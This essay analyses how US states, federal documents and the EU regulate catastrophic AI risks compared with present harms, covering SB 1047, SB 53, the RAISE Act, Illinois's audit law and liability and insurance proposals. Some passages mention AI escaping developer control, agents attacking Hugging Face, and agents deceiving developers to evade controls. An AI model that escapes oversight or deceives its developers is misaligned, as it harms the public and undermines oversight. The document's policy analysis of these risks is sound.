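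These lists show who took part, but not what they said or whether it changed any report. Industry influence is a less natural explanation because committees didn't avoid the subjects most likely to lead to rules for companies. Their reports often discuss discrimination and a lack of transparency, and both concerns have led to proposals for binding rules. Leading AI developers also discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks in their own safety policies, so it isn't obvious that companies would want states to ignore these risks.

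Industry participation may have influenced the reports' tone. Committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, and Migineishvili and colleagues observe that the committees rarely considered slowing or refusing its adoption. But it is hard to tell whether industry participation caused this, because a governor who wants AI to help the economy will probably ask a committee to study that and also invite companies to advise it. The Wisconsin speakers were a reasonable choice for a task force on jobs, and a different panel might not have talked about weapons either.

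A shortage of relevant expertise is at least as plausible an explanation. None of Washington's 19 seats is for a specialist in biosecurity or national security. Oregon required voting members to know at least two of five fields: computer science, AI, the technology industry, workforce development and data privacy. Indiana's law provided for a member with expertise in AI or cybersecurity, but the task force's remit was so narrow that this member had little reason to discuss attacks on the power grid.

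Many legislators know little about AI. Joe Nguyen, who sponsored the Washington bill, said that "a lot of legislators" don't fully understand it, according to Government Technology's *Washington State Lawmakers Approve AI Task Force Bill*. Migineishvili and colleagues say that policymakers often lack the technical knowledge and resources to develop AI policy, citing a 2022 and 2023 survey of local US officials by Hatz and colleagues. A general lack of knowledge doesn't explain why committees noticed fraud but missed weapons, but a lack of specialists might, because anyone can understand a scam, while it takes training to judge whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus.

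Researchers could test both explanations by comparing drafts of the reports with the comments that committees received. A passage on weapons that disappeared after a company objected to it would be evidence of influence. If no draft had such a passage and no adviser raised the subject, lack of expertise would be the more likely explanation.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying and campaign money probably matter more for bills than for committee reports. The reports have no legal force, so companies have less to gain or lose from them than from a binding rule. Many of the people who write the reports also never run for office, while a legislator who votes on a bill may need donations for the next election.

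The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't measure what the lobbying achieved, because the same budget may also pay for work on taxes, data centers and chip exports. Campaign donations are also hard to interpret, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Groups that want stricter AI rules also lobby and donate, so a full account would have to include spending on both sides.

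Changes to a policy's text are better evidence. In the 2026 executive order on advanced models, for example, the White House settled on a much shorter period of early government access than it first proposed, as some in the industry wanted. This suggests that companies had some influence, but officials may have decided for their own reasons that the original period was too long. Distinguishing between these explanations would require notes from the meetings or an account from someone who worked on the draft.

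## Whether present harms and rare catastrophes compete for attention

A committee that spends its meetings on discrimination and job losses may have no time left for weapons. Many people who work on present harms fear the reverse, that warnings about catastrophe will draw lawmakers' attention away from the people AI is already hurting. Both worries assume that total attention to AI is roughly fixed.

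### Where attention runs out

Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that people and institutions have finite attention. A government therefore can't make everything a priority. Suppose a committee has 12 hours of hearings for eight subjects, or 90 minutes each. Adding a ninth subject and dividing the time equally would leave 80 minutes for each. If the chair gave the ninth subject three hours, the others would get about 68 minutes each.

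The total attention a legislature gives to AI isn't always fixed, though. Alarm about AI could lead it to add meetings, hire staff, or take time from an unrelated issue such as road safety.

Lack of hearing time is a more plausible reason for state committees to have left out weapons than lack of space in their reports. Adding a sentence takes almost no space, but a committee may need to hear from a specialist witness before it feels able to write that sentence. Present harms compete with weapons for hearing time, but so do AI's potential benefits. An afternoon on attracting AI companies leaves less time for weapons, just as an afternoon on biased hiring tools does. Migineishvili and colleagues found that in 11 of the 18 reports, committees looked for ways to use AI for economic growth, and in 10 they wanted to improve government operations.

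Researchers could test whether harms compete for attention by comparing the reports. The reports that cover the most present harms should mention weapons least often if harms compete, and most often if some committees are simply more thorough. The result would be tentative because only three reports mention weapons.

### The case that catastrophic risk is a distraction

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR. They wrote that AI's harms "are real and present" and result from the choices of people and companies. They said the letter ignored exploited workers and "massive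 data theft" in favor of imagined digital minds. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* gave examples of the labor harms. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. A pause on new models would not help either group. A tax on AI companies to fund the arts might help the artists, but AI Snake Oil argued that a pause distracts from debate about such policies.

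Critics also object to who gets to define the danger. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price disputes, urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." The editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation. In a post quoted by Goudarzi (2023), Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from their own practices. El Louadi (2025) made the same charge in *Humanity in the Age of AI* and named surveillance and concentrated power as the neglected problems. The power of the largest technology companies is also the main concern of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*.

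The critics' argument about the agenda is their most persuasive. A company can warn about a future model without changing anything it sells today, while a rule on hiring software or on data workers' pay would cost it money immediately.

The critics mostly object to talk of human extinction, not to concern about cyberattacks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. It also listed cyberattacks among the near-term risks that deserved attention, and said that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. A state committee could fully accept the argument that apocalyptic fears are a distraction and still write about an attack on the power grid, though it would have more reason to leave out AI that pursues its own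 goals.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) splits the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The paper finds little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, for instance, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. On the fourth claim, the paper points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

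Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter the critics were answering, so the paper isn't neutral. Its examples show that governments can act on both kinds of harm, but not how much more governments would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The case that familiar harms crowd out severe ones

The law scholar Kevin Frazier makes nearly the opposite complaint in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. Frazier argues that lawmakers concentrate on deepfakes, bias, privacy and transparency, which existing law could mostly handle with modest changes, and that they have done little about AI that helps small groups make biological weapons or that finds and attacks weak points in infrastructure on its own. Frazier wants governments to put most of their effort into what AI makes possible for the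 first time, and to leave "boring AI," such as tutoring and scheduling software, to older laws.

Harms are hard to sort this way. Frazier concedes that privacy is a borderline case, because AI can infer a pregnancy or an illness that someone never disclosed. Older laws also cover hacking and weapons, so if such laws were a reason to neglect discrimination, they would be an equally good reason to neglect hacking and weapons. A new kind of harm also isn't necessarily a larger one. Still, the critics' fear has some basis, since Frazier explicitly wants to move regulators' attention away from familiar harms.

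Politicians have reason to start with harms that voters can see. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise public concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. Chatbots that harm children are an especially powerful example. Parents have sued AI companies after their children died by suicide, and a poll cited in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* found that 90% of Americans want Congress to put children's safety ahead of the industry's growth. By April 2026, lawmakers were increasingly focused on the danger to children, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

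### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

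Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group saw headlines about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

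Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
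|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact supports the distraction theory, and it did not appear in the third experiment. That experiment provides stronger evidence because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the earlier experiments rated only one statement for each. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

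Some readers have overstated the result. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. The analysis also focuses on whether existential threats distract people from immediate harms. A state committee that left out weapons would more likely have been distracted by immediate harms.

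A bigger problem is that rating scales don't make people choose between harms. Someone can rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a legislator can't spend the same hour on both. Public concern could rise for every AI harm while the number of hearings stayed the same, and a committee chair would still have to choose which harms to cover. The experiments are good evidence of what people worry about, but only indirect evidence of what legislatures do.

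### What legislatures passed

Records of hearing hours, drafting requests and agency budgets would show more directly whether present harms and rare catastrophes compete for attention, but no published study appears to have sorted these records by type of AI harm. Counts of bills and laws are the next best evidence.

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Companion chatbots drew the most legislative activity, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. (The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts 16 chatbot laws.) Only a handful of states introduced broad safety bills for frontier models like those California and New York enacted in 2025, and only Illinois legislators had passed one. Brennen also describes a "near total collapse"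 of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination over the same months.

This pattern doesn't fit either side's theory well. Under both theories, laws on frontier models should have increased as discrimination laws disappeared, either because fear of catastrophe had displaced concern about discrimination or because the decline of discrimination laws had made room for them. Instead, neither subject did well, while chatbots, data centers and consumer protection gained.

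Work on chatbots may have taken legislators' time from both, but federal pressure is another possible explanation. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws indicated that laws on child safety and data centers should be left alone, so legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government had good reason to choose those subjects. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted a lot of attention anyway.

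Colorado's law on present AI harms lost ground because of opposition to regulation, not because of a preference for regulating catastrophic risks. The 2024 law required companies to take care that their AI systems didn't discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators removed that duty in May 2026, along with requirements for impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. The governor, who had had doubts about the law since signing it, quickly approved the change, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes. xAI had sued to block the law, and the Justice Department had moved to join the case.

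The European Union also weakened protections, citing the need to reduce burdens on business. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a May 2026 agreement delayed the AI Act's duties for systems that pose high risks to people's rights from August 2026 to December 2027. The agreement kept the requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights and, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, banned some additional practices. Neither group attributes the delay to concern about catastrophic risk.

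Legislatures can also consider many subjects at once. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that at the start of the 2026 sessions, at least a dozen states were considering proposals on each of several subjects, including frontier models, chatbots, automated decisions and pricing algorithms. Competition for attention may matter more later, when leaders decide which bills get a vote.

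### Whether security already comes first

In 2026, TechTarget reported that risks tied to cybersecurity, misuse and national security often get immediate attention, while fairness, transparency, labor and concentration of power are addressed later. Its main example is the June executive order on advanced models, which followed a cybersecurity scare. It suggests that security risks are addressed sooner because agencies already exist to handle them. Brennen adds that the Trump administration, though opposed to state rules on frontier models, has restricted or delayed some releases on national security grounds.

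The document counts support part of this diagnosis. The last column of the table uses figures from Hung and colleagues to show what share of the federal documents that mention each risk also set out detailed measures. The table gives second figures for weapons in case their paper swapped the results for weapons and fraud.

| Category | State reports | Federal documents | Federal mentions with detailed measures |
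|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 16% or 23% | 43% or 39% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 24% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 5% | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 16% | 3% | 5% |

TechTarget's claim holds at the federal level for labor and concentration of power. Only one of the 684 federal documents sets out detailed measures against concentration of power. The claim is weaker for fairness, which comes up less often than weapons but, when it does come up, gets detailed measures about as often as weapons do. The claim is wrong for transparency, at least in these documents, which end in January 2026. In state reports the order is almost reversed, with fairness, transparency and jobs far ahead of weapons.

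Both levels of government neglect concentration of power and AI that pursues its own goals. People who call catastrophic risk a distraction often emphasize the first, while the second is the risk they most often dismiss. Hung and colleagues observe that coverage is thinnest where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for them. Both subjects fit that description, which explains their neglect better than competition between them does.

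Present harms and catastrophes are also harder to separate than people in this debate imply. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with pragmatic new measures. According to TechTarget, these included inequality and unemployment, concentration of power and environmental harm, as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. A legislator who works on the power of AI companies may therefore be addressing both present harms and catastrophic risks.

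### Measures that serve both, and choices that remain

Some measures against present harms could also reduce severe ones. The children's safety bill described in *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Curtis's office, would require annual independent audits of chatbot providers and a system for reporting incidents. People who worry about weapons want much the same tools. A law that gives independent outside testers access to a company's models and protects employees who report problems could cover the risks of both self-harm and nerve agents.

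The tests would still differ. An auditor who poses as a distressed teenager in simulated conversations with a chatbot learns nothing about whether it can help someone make a virus. Judging that takes biologists and sometimes classified information. A law that pays only for child-safety audits creates a useful framework but provides little direct protection against weapons.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Transformer that separate laws for separate risks could become a patchwork. He would prefer a federal requirement for transparency and audits that includes risks to children. That would avoid duplicate legal requirements, but a broad bill also has more opponents. California legislators weakened a children's bill that originally required safety audits of AI products. Governor Newsom vetoed even the weaker version in 2025 because it might have kept minors from using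 chatbots at all.

Other measures help with only one kind of harm. Banning chatbots that encourage emotional attachment could protect teenagers without making a biological attack less likely. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, acknowledge that removing biased and toxic material from training data might do little against existential risk. A government that could fund only one program would have to choose which kind of harm to reduce.

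A measure against one harm sometimes makes another worse. Monitoring users' questions for signs of a weapons plot means more surveillance of everyone else. Strict licensing could keep dangerous models away from attackers, but the costs would be hardest on small companies, which could leave more power with the largest developers. Federal preemption could create the most direct conflict, if Congress adopted safety rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws on discrimination or labor.

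## Laws and tools that address catastrophic AI harm

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic harm from AI, and the European Union enforces similar rules for the most advanced models. One law that binds every leading developer could do more than hundreds of documents that mention weapons in passing. Its effect depends on which harms its definitions cover and what it requires developers to do about them.

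### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It defined three main kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
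- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties."

Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. They would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $200 million to train, those maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million.

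The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms and that large AI models could make it easier. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because of the weak evidence discussed earlier. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives two other main reasons. Rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill also didn't account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

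The first objection is fair for any threshold based on computing power, but it supports covering more models better than it supports covering none. The second makes more sense for hiring software than for weapons, because a model that can help a novice make a virus can do so whether its developer sells it as a hospital tool or a homework helper.

### Three state laws with the same definition

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a narrower bill on their recommendations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

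- give expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths could meet the legal definition. The survey by Saeri and colleagues (1 million deaths) and the epidemic forecasts (100,000 deaths) used much higher thresholds, so their estimates don't measure how often an event would meet that definition.

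All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers who work on these risks. Only the larger developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report incidents but would face no such penalty for hiding one.

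Legislators had weakened the bill to satisfy its opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm, when there might still be time to prevent that harm.

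New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original identified large developers by what they spent on computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It also lowers the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

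New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their framework. It also creates an office, funded by developers, that can write further rules. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers, a requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 7, 2026, and the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial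 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. These risks have a significant impact on the EU market, either because a model reaches many people or because it could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (Compliance Hub gives the same figure), which is a tenth of the American states' threshold.

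Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and regulators presume that companies following it comply with the Act. Gilbert + Tobin lists the code's four systemic risks as CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people's behavior and opinions.

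The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits its signatories to more than publishing a plan. They accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art safety methods, and they agree to keep systemic risks "acceptable," according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Developers have some freedom to decide what "acceptable" means, but the EU's AI Office can now challenge their decision. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

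The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Who has the main duties | Minimum harm | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | 10% of computing cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | $1 million per violation |
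| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | No fixed number | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The difference in practice will depend on whether the AI Office uses its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months will determine whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code.

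### One cyberattack under each definition

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack a power grid, destroying $2 billion worth of equipment but killing nobody. Whether the state laws cover the attack depends mostly on what the model did. The table shows five versions of the attack. The last column assumes the grid is in Europe.

| Version of the attack | SB 1047 | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU code |
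|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives precise instructions and people carry them out | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The model carries out the attack with nobody supervising | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| The same, but with $800 million in damage | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The model does most of the work and the gang makes the critical decisions | Covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
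| The model escapes its developer's control and attacks the grid | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

The largest gap in the state laws is that expert help with a cyberattack can't count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage the attack does, even though expert help with a nerve agent can. The drafters may not have wanted developers to be held responsible for every hacker who uses a coding assistant. SB 1047 dealt with that problem by counting help with a cyberattack only if the model gave precise instructions, the attack caused at least $500 million in damage, and an ordinary person could not easily find the information elsewhere.

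The fourth version resembles the largely automated intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025. The state laws don't specify whose oversight counts, so a developer could argue that the definition excludes such an attack because the attackers supervised it.

Courts might also exclude most of the cost of a long blackout. The state laws count damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, but most of that cost is lost business. If courts did not treat lost business as property, an attack that cost the economy $10 billion but broke little equipment could fall below the threshold.

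An attack outside the definition would still be a crime, and victims could still sue. But the developer would not have to plan for that kind of attack in its framework, and might not have to report it afterward. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Unless someone was injured, OpenAI would probably have to report it under California's definition only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it, and it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

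### How far the laws close the gap

The state laws cover the harm that state committees neglected most, AI pursuing its own goals. All three laws apply to a model that escapes its developer's control, and California's legislative findings list loss of control as a concern. The laws give developers detailed duties, but a count of documents would give SB 53 the same weight as a bill with a single sentence about bioweapons.

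However, the three laws share a definition and therefore its omissions, and they leave most safety decisions to the developer. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company that promises to withhold any model that helps novices make a virus, then releases one anyway, could owe $1 million in California. A second company that promises only to "consider" its test results, and does so before releasing an equally dangerous model, would owe nothing because it followed its framework. An Illinois auditor might also find the second company in full compliance.

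Companies therefore have a reason to make weaker promises. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because researchers, customers and legislators can compare the frameworks, and because the laws ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But none of the three state laws lets the state block a model's release because the model is too dangerous. SB 1047 would have banned such releases and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban.

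### Compliance costs, capture and state power

Developers and trade groups object to the cost of these laws. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share from the largest developers. If ten companies each paid that much, the laws would have to lower the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000 to break even, using the earlier calculation. Whether that is plausible depends on whether the reports lead someone to fix a dangerous weakness. Nearly identical rules in every state keep the cost down, and the laws also allow states to accept equivalent federal incident reporting.

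Another concern is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. For example, large developers could favor strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. SB 53 doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and several industry groups opposed it or wanted to change it. Anthropic supported it, but so did labor and civil society groups.

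Capture could also make the rules too weak. SB 53 turns an existing practice of the leading developers into a legal duty and requires them to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices." Legislators dropped the audits and most of the proposed penalty to meet opponents' concerns. This looks more like ordinary bargaining than capture, but the resulting law requires little more of the leading companies than they were already doing. Audits by people with no stake in the developer are a partial remedy.

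Civil liberties are a stronger reason for caution about some proposals. SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to identify their customers, keep records of customers' internet addresses and how they paid, and assess whether customers planned to train a covered model. Few customers buy that much computing, so the burden on ordinary people would have been small, but a government could later apply the same system much more widely.

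The state laws avoid this kind of monitoring, but they limit what the public can learn. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and companies can redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or national security. Both rules make sense, since a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers. The laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to plan for a terrorist using its model to make a weapon, but not for a federal agency lawfully using the model in a way that killed many people.

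### Risk registers and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

A government can also give rare catastrophes weight by requiring officials to assess them on a schedule, whether or not one has been in the news. The United Kingdom does this with its National Risk Register, which places threats on a grid of likelihood and impact, using a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. Officials have to estimate how likely an engineered epidemic is and how many people it could kill, even if they have never seen one.

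However, registers can miss some of the worst risks. A "reasonable" worst case leaves out the most extreme outcomes, which may account for much of the expected loss. The British register also assesses deliberate attacks over only two years, and a 0.3% annual risk comes to just 0.6% over that period. The 2023 edition listed AI among its chronic risks, which it described separately instead of placing on the grid.

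Congress passed the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 as part of the annual defense bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to repeat it every ten years. The research organization RAND published the first assessment in 2024, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The law also calls for a strategy to protect civilians and an exercise to test it.

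The act addresses the short time horizons of elected officials, but its ten-year assessment cycle is too slow for AI. The first assessment came out before any model could take over a simulated company network without help, and the next could be a decade away. The act also places no duties on AI developers. Its main value is that it makes someone in government responsible for the subject, which a temporary state committee can't do.

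### Making developers pay for the risk

A company that had to pay for all the harm its models caused would have good reason to prevent that harm. This incentive weakens when the damage would exceed the company's worth, because the company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million. It would lose money by spending $50 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would save society ten times as much.

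Insurance could help, but it can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers do enough to offset this, for example by inspecting companies, charging more for greater risks, refusing to cover reckless behavior and funding safety research. A broad requirement to buy insurance could lead to cheap policies for routine accidents. Trout instead suggests requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized mutual insurer they own together. Each member would have a financial reason to care about the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

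No private insurer could pay for the largest disasters. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The United States already supports insurance for nuclear accidents and terrorism. But it based nuclear operators' fees on how much power a plant could produce, so making a plant safer did not lower its fee.

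To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay people more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In simplified form, the score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30% of respondents chose an answer and they had predicted that 15% would, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If most other people answer honestly, each person does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

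The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but if nearly all of them misjudged the chance of an engineered epidemic, their honest answers would still produce the wrong fee. The objection that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy therefore applies fully here. A rough fee could still be better than none, because without one developers pay nothing in advance for the part of a disaster's damage they could never afford to cover.

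The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that indicate a risk of uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such accidents may be hard to find, that juries would struggle to judge how closely an accident relates to a catastrophe, and that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Developers might also spend more on lawyers than on safety. Weil's proposal would work best where smaller accidents precede a catastrophe, as they might if an AI system repeatedly slipped out of its developer's control. A terrorist's first successful biological attack might come without any earlier accident for which a court could award extra damages.

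### Kolt's principles and RAND's expert panel

The law professor Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that both markets and lawmakers neglect unlikely, large-scale harms from AI. Companies compete to build more capable systems and don't bear most of the cost to society if something goes wrong, while ordinary risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure. Kolt proposes five principles for regulators:

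- anticipate large-scale harms
- use several different strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason
- choose strategies that can expand as AI spreads
- keep testing new ones
- give more weight to worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits

Using several strategies makes sense when nobody knows which will work. Model testing, DNA screening and hospital preparation could each fail, but probably not for the same reason. If each failed 30% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail together only 2.7% of the time. Three state laws with the same definition of catastrophic harm don't offer this protection, because they all leave out the same harms.

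To apply the last principle, an agency must decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcome. Doubling the weight would halve the risk reduction a rule needs to justify its cost, and a large enough weight could justify almost any rule. The agency would also need a reason for the extra weight, such as risk aversion or irreversible harm, because expected loss already counts deaths in full. Kolt's complaint that regulators had neglected general-purpose models was fair when the article appeared in 2023, but the EU's rules and the three state laws have since addressed part of it.

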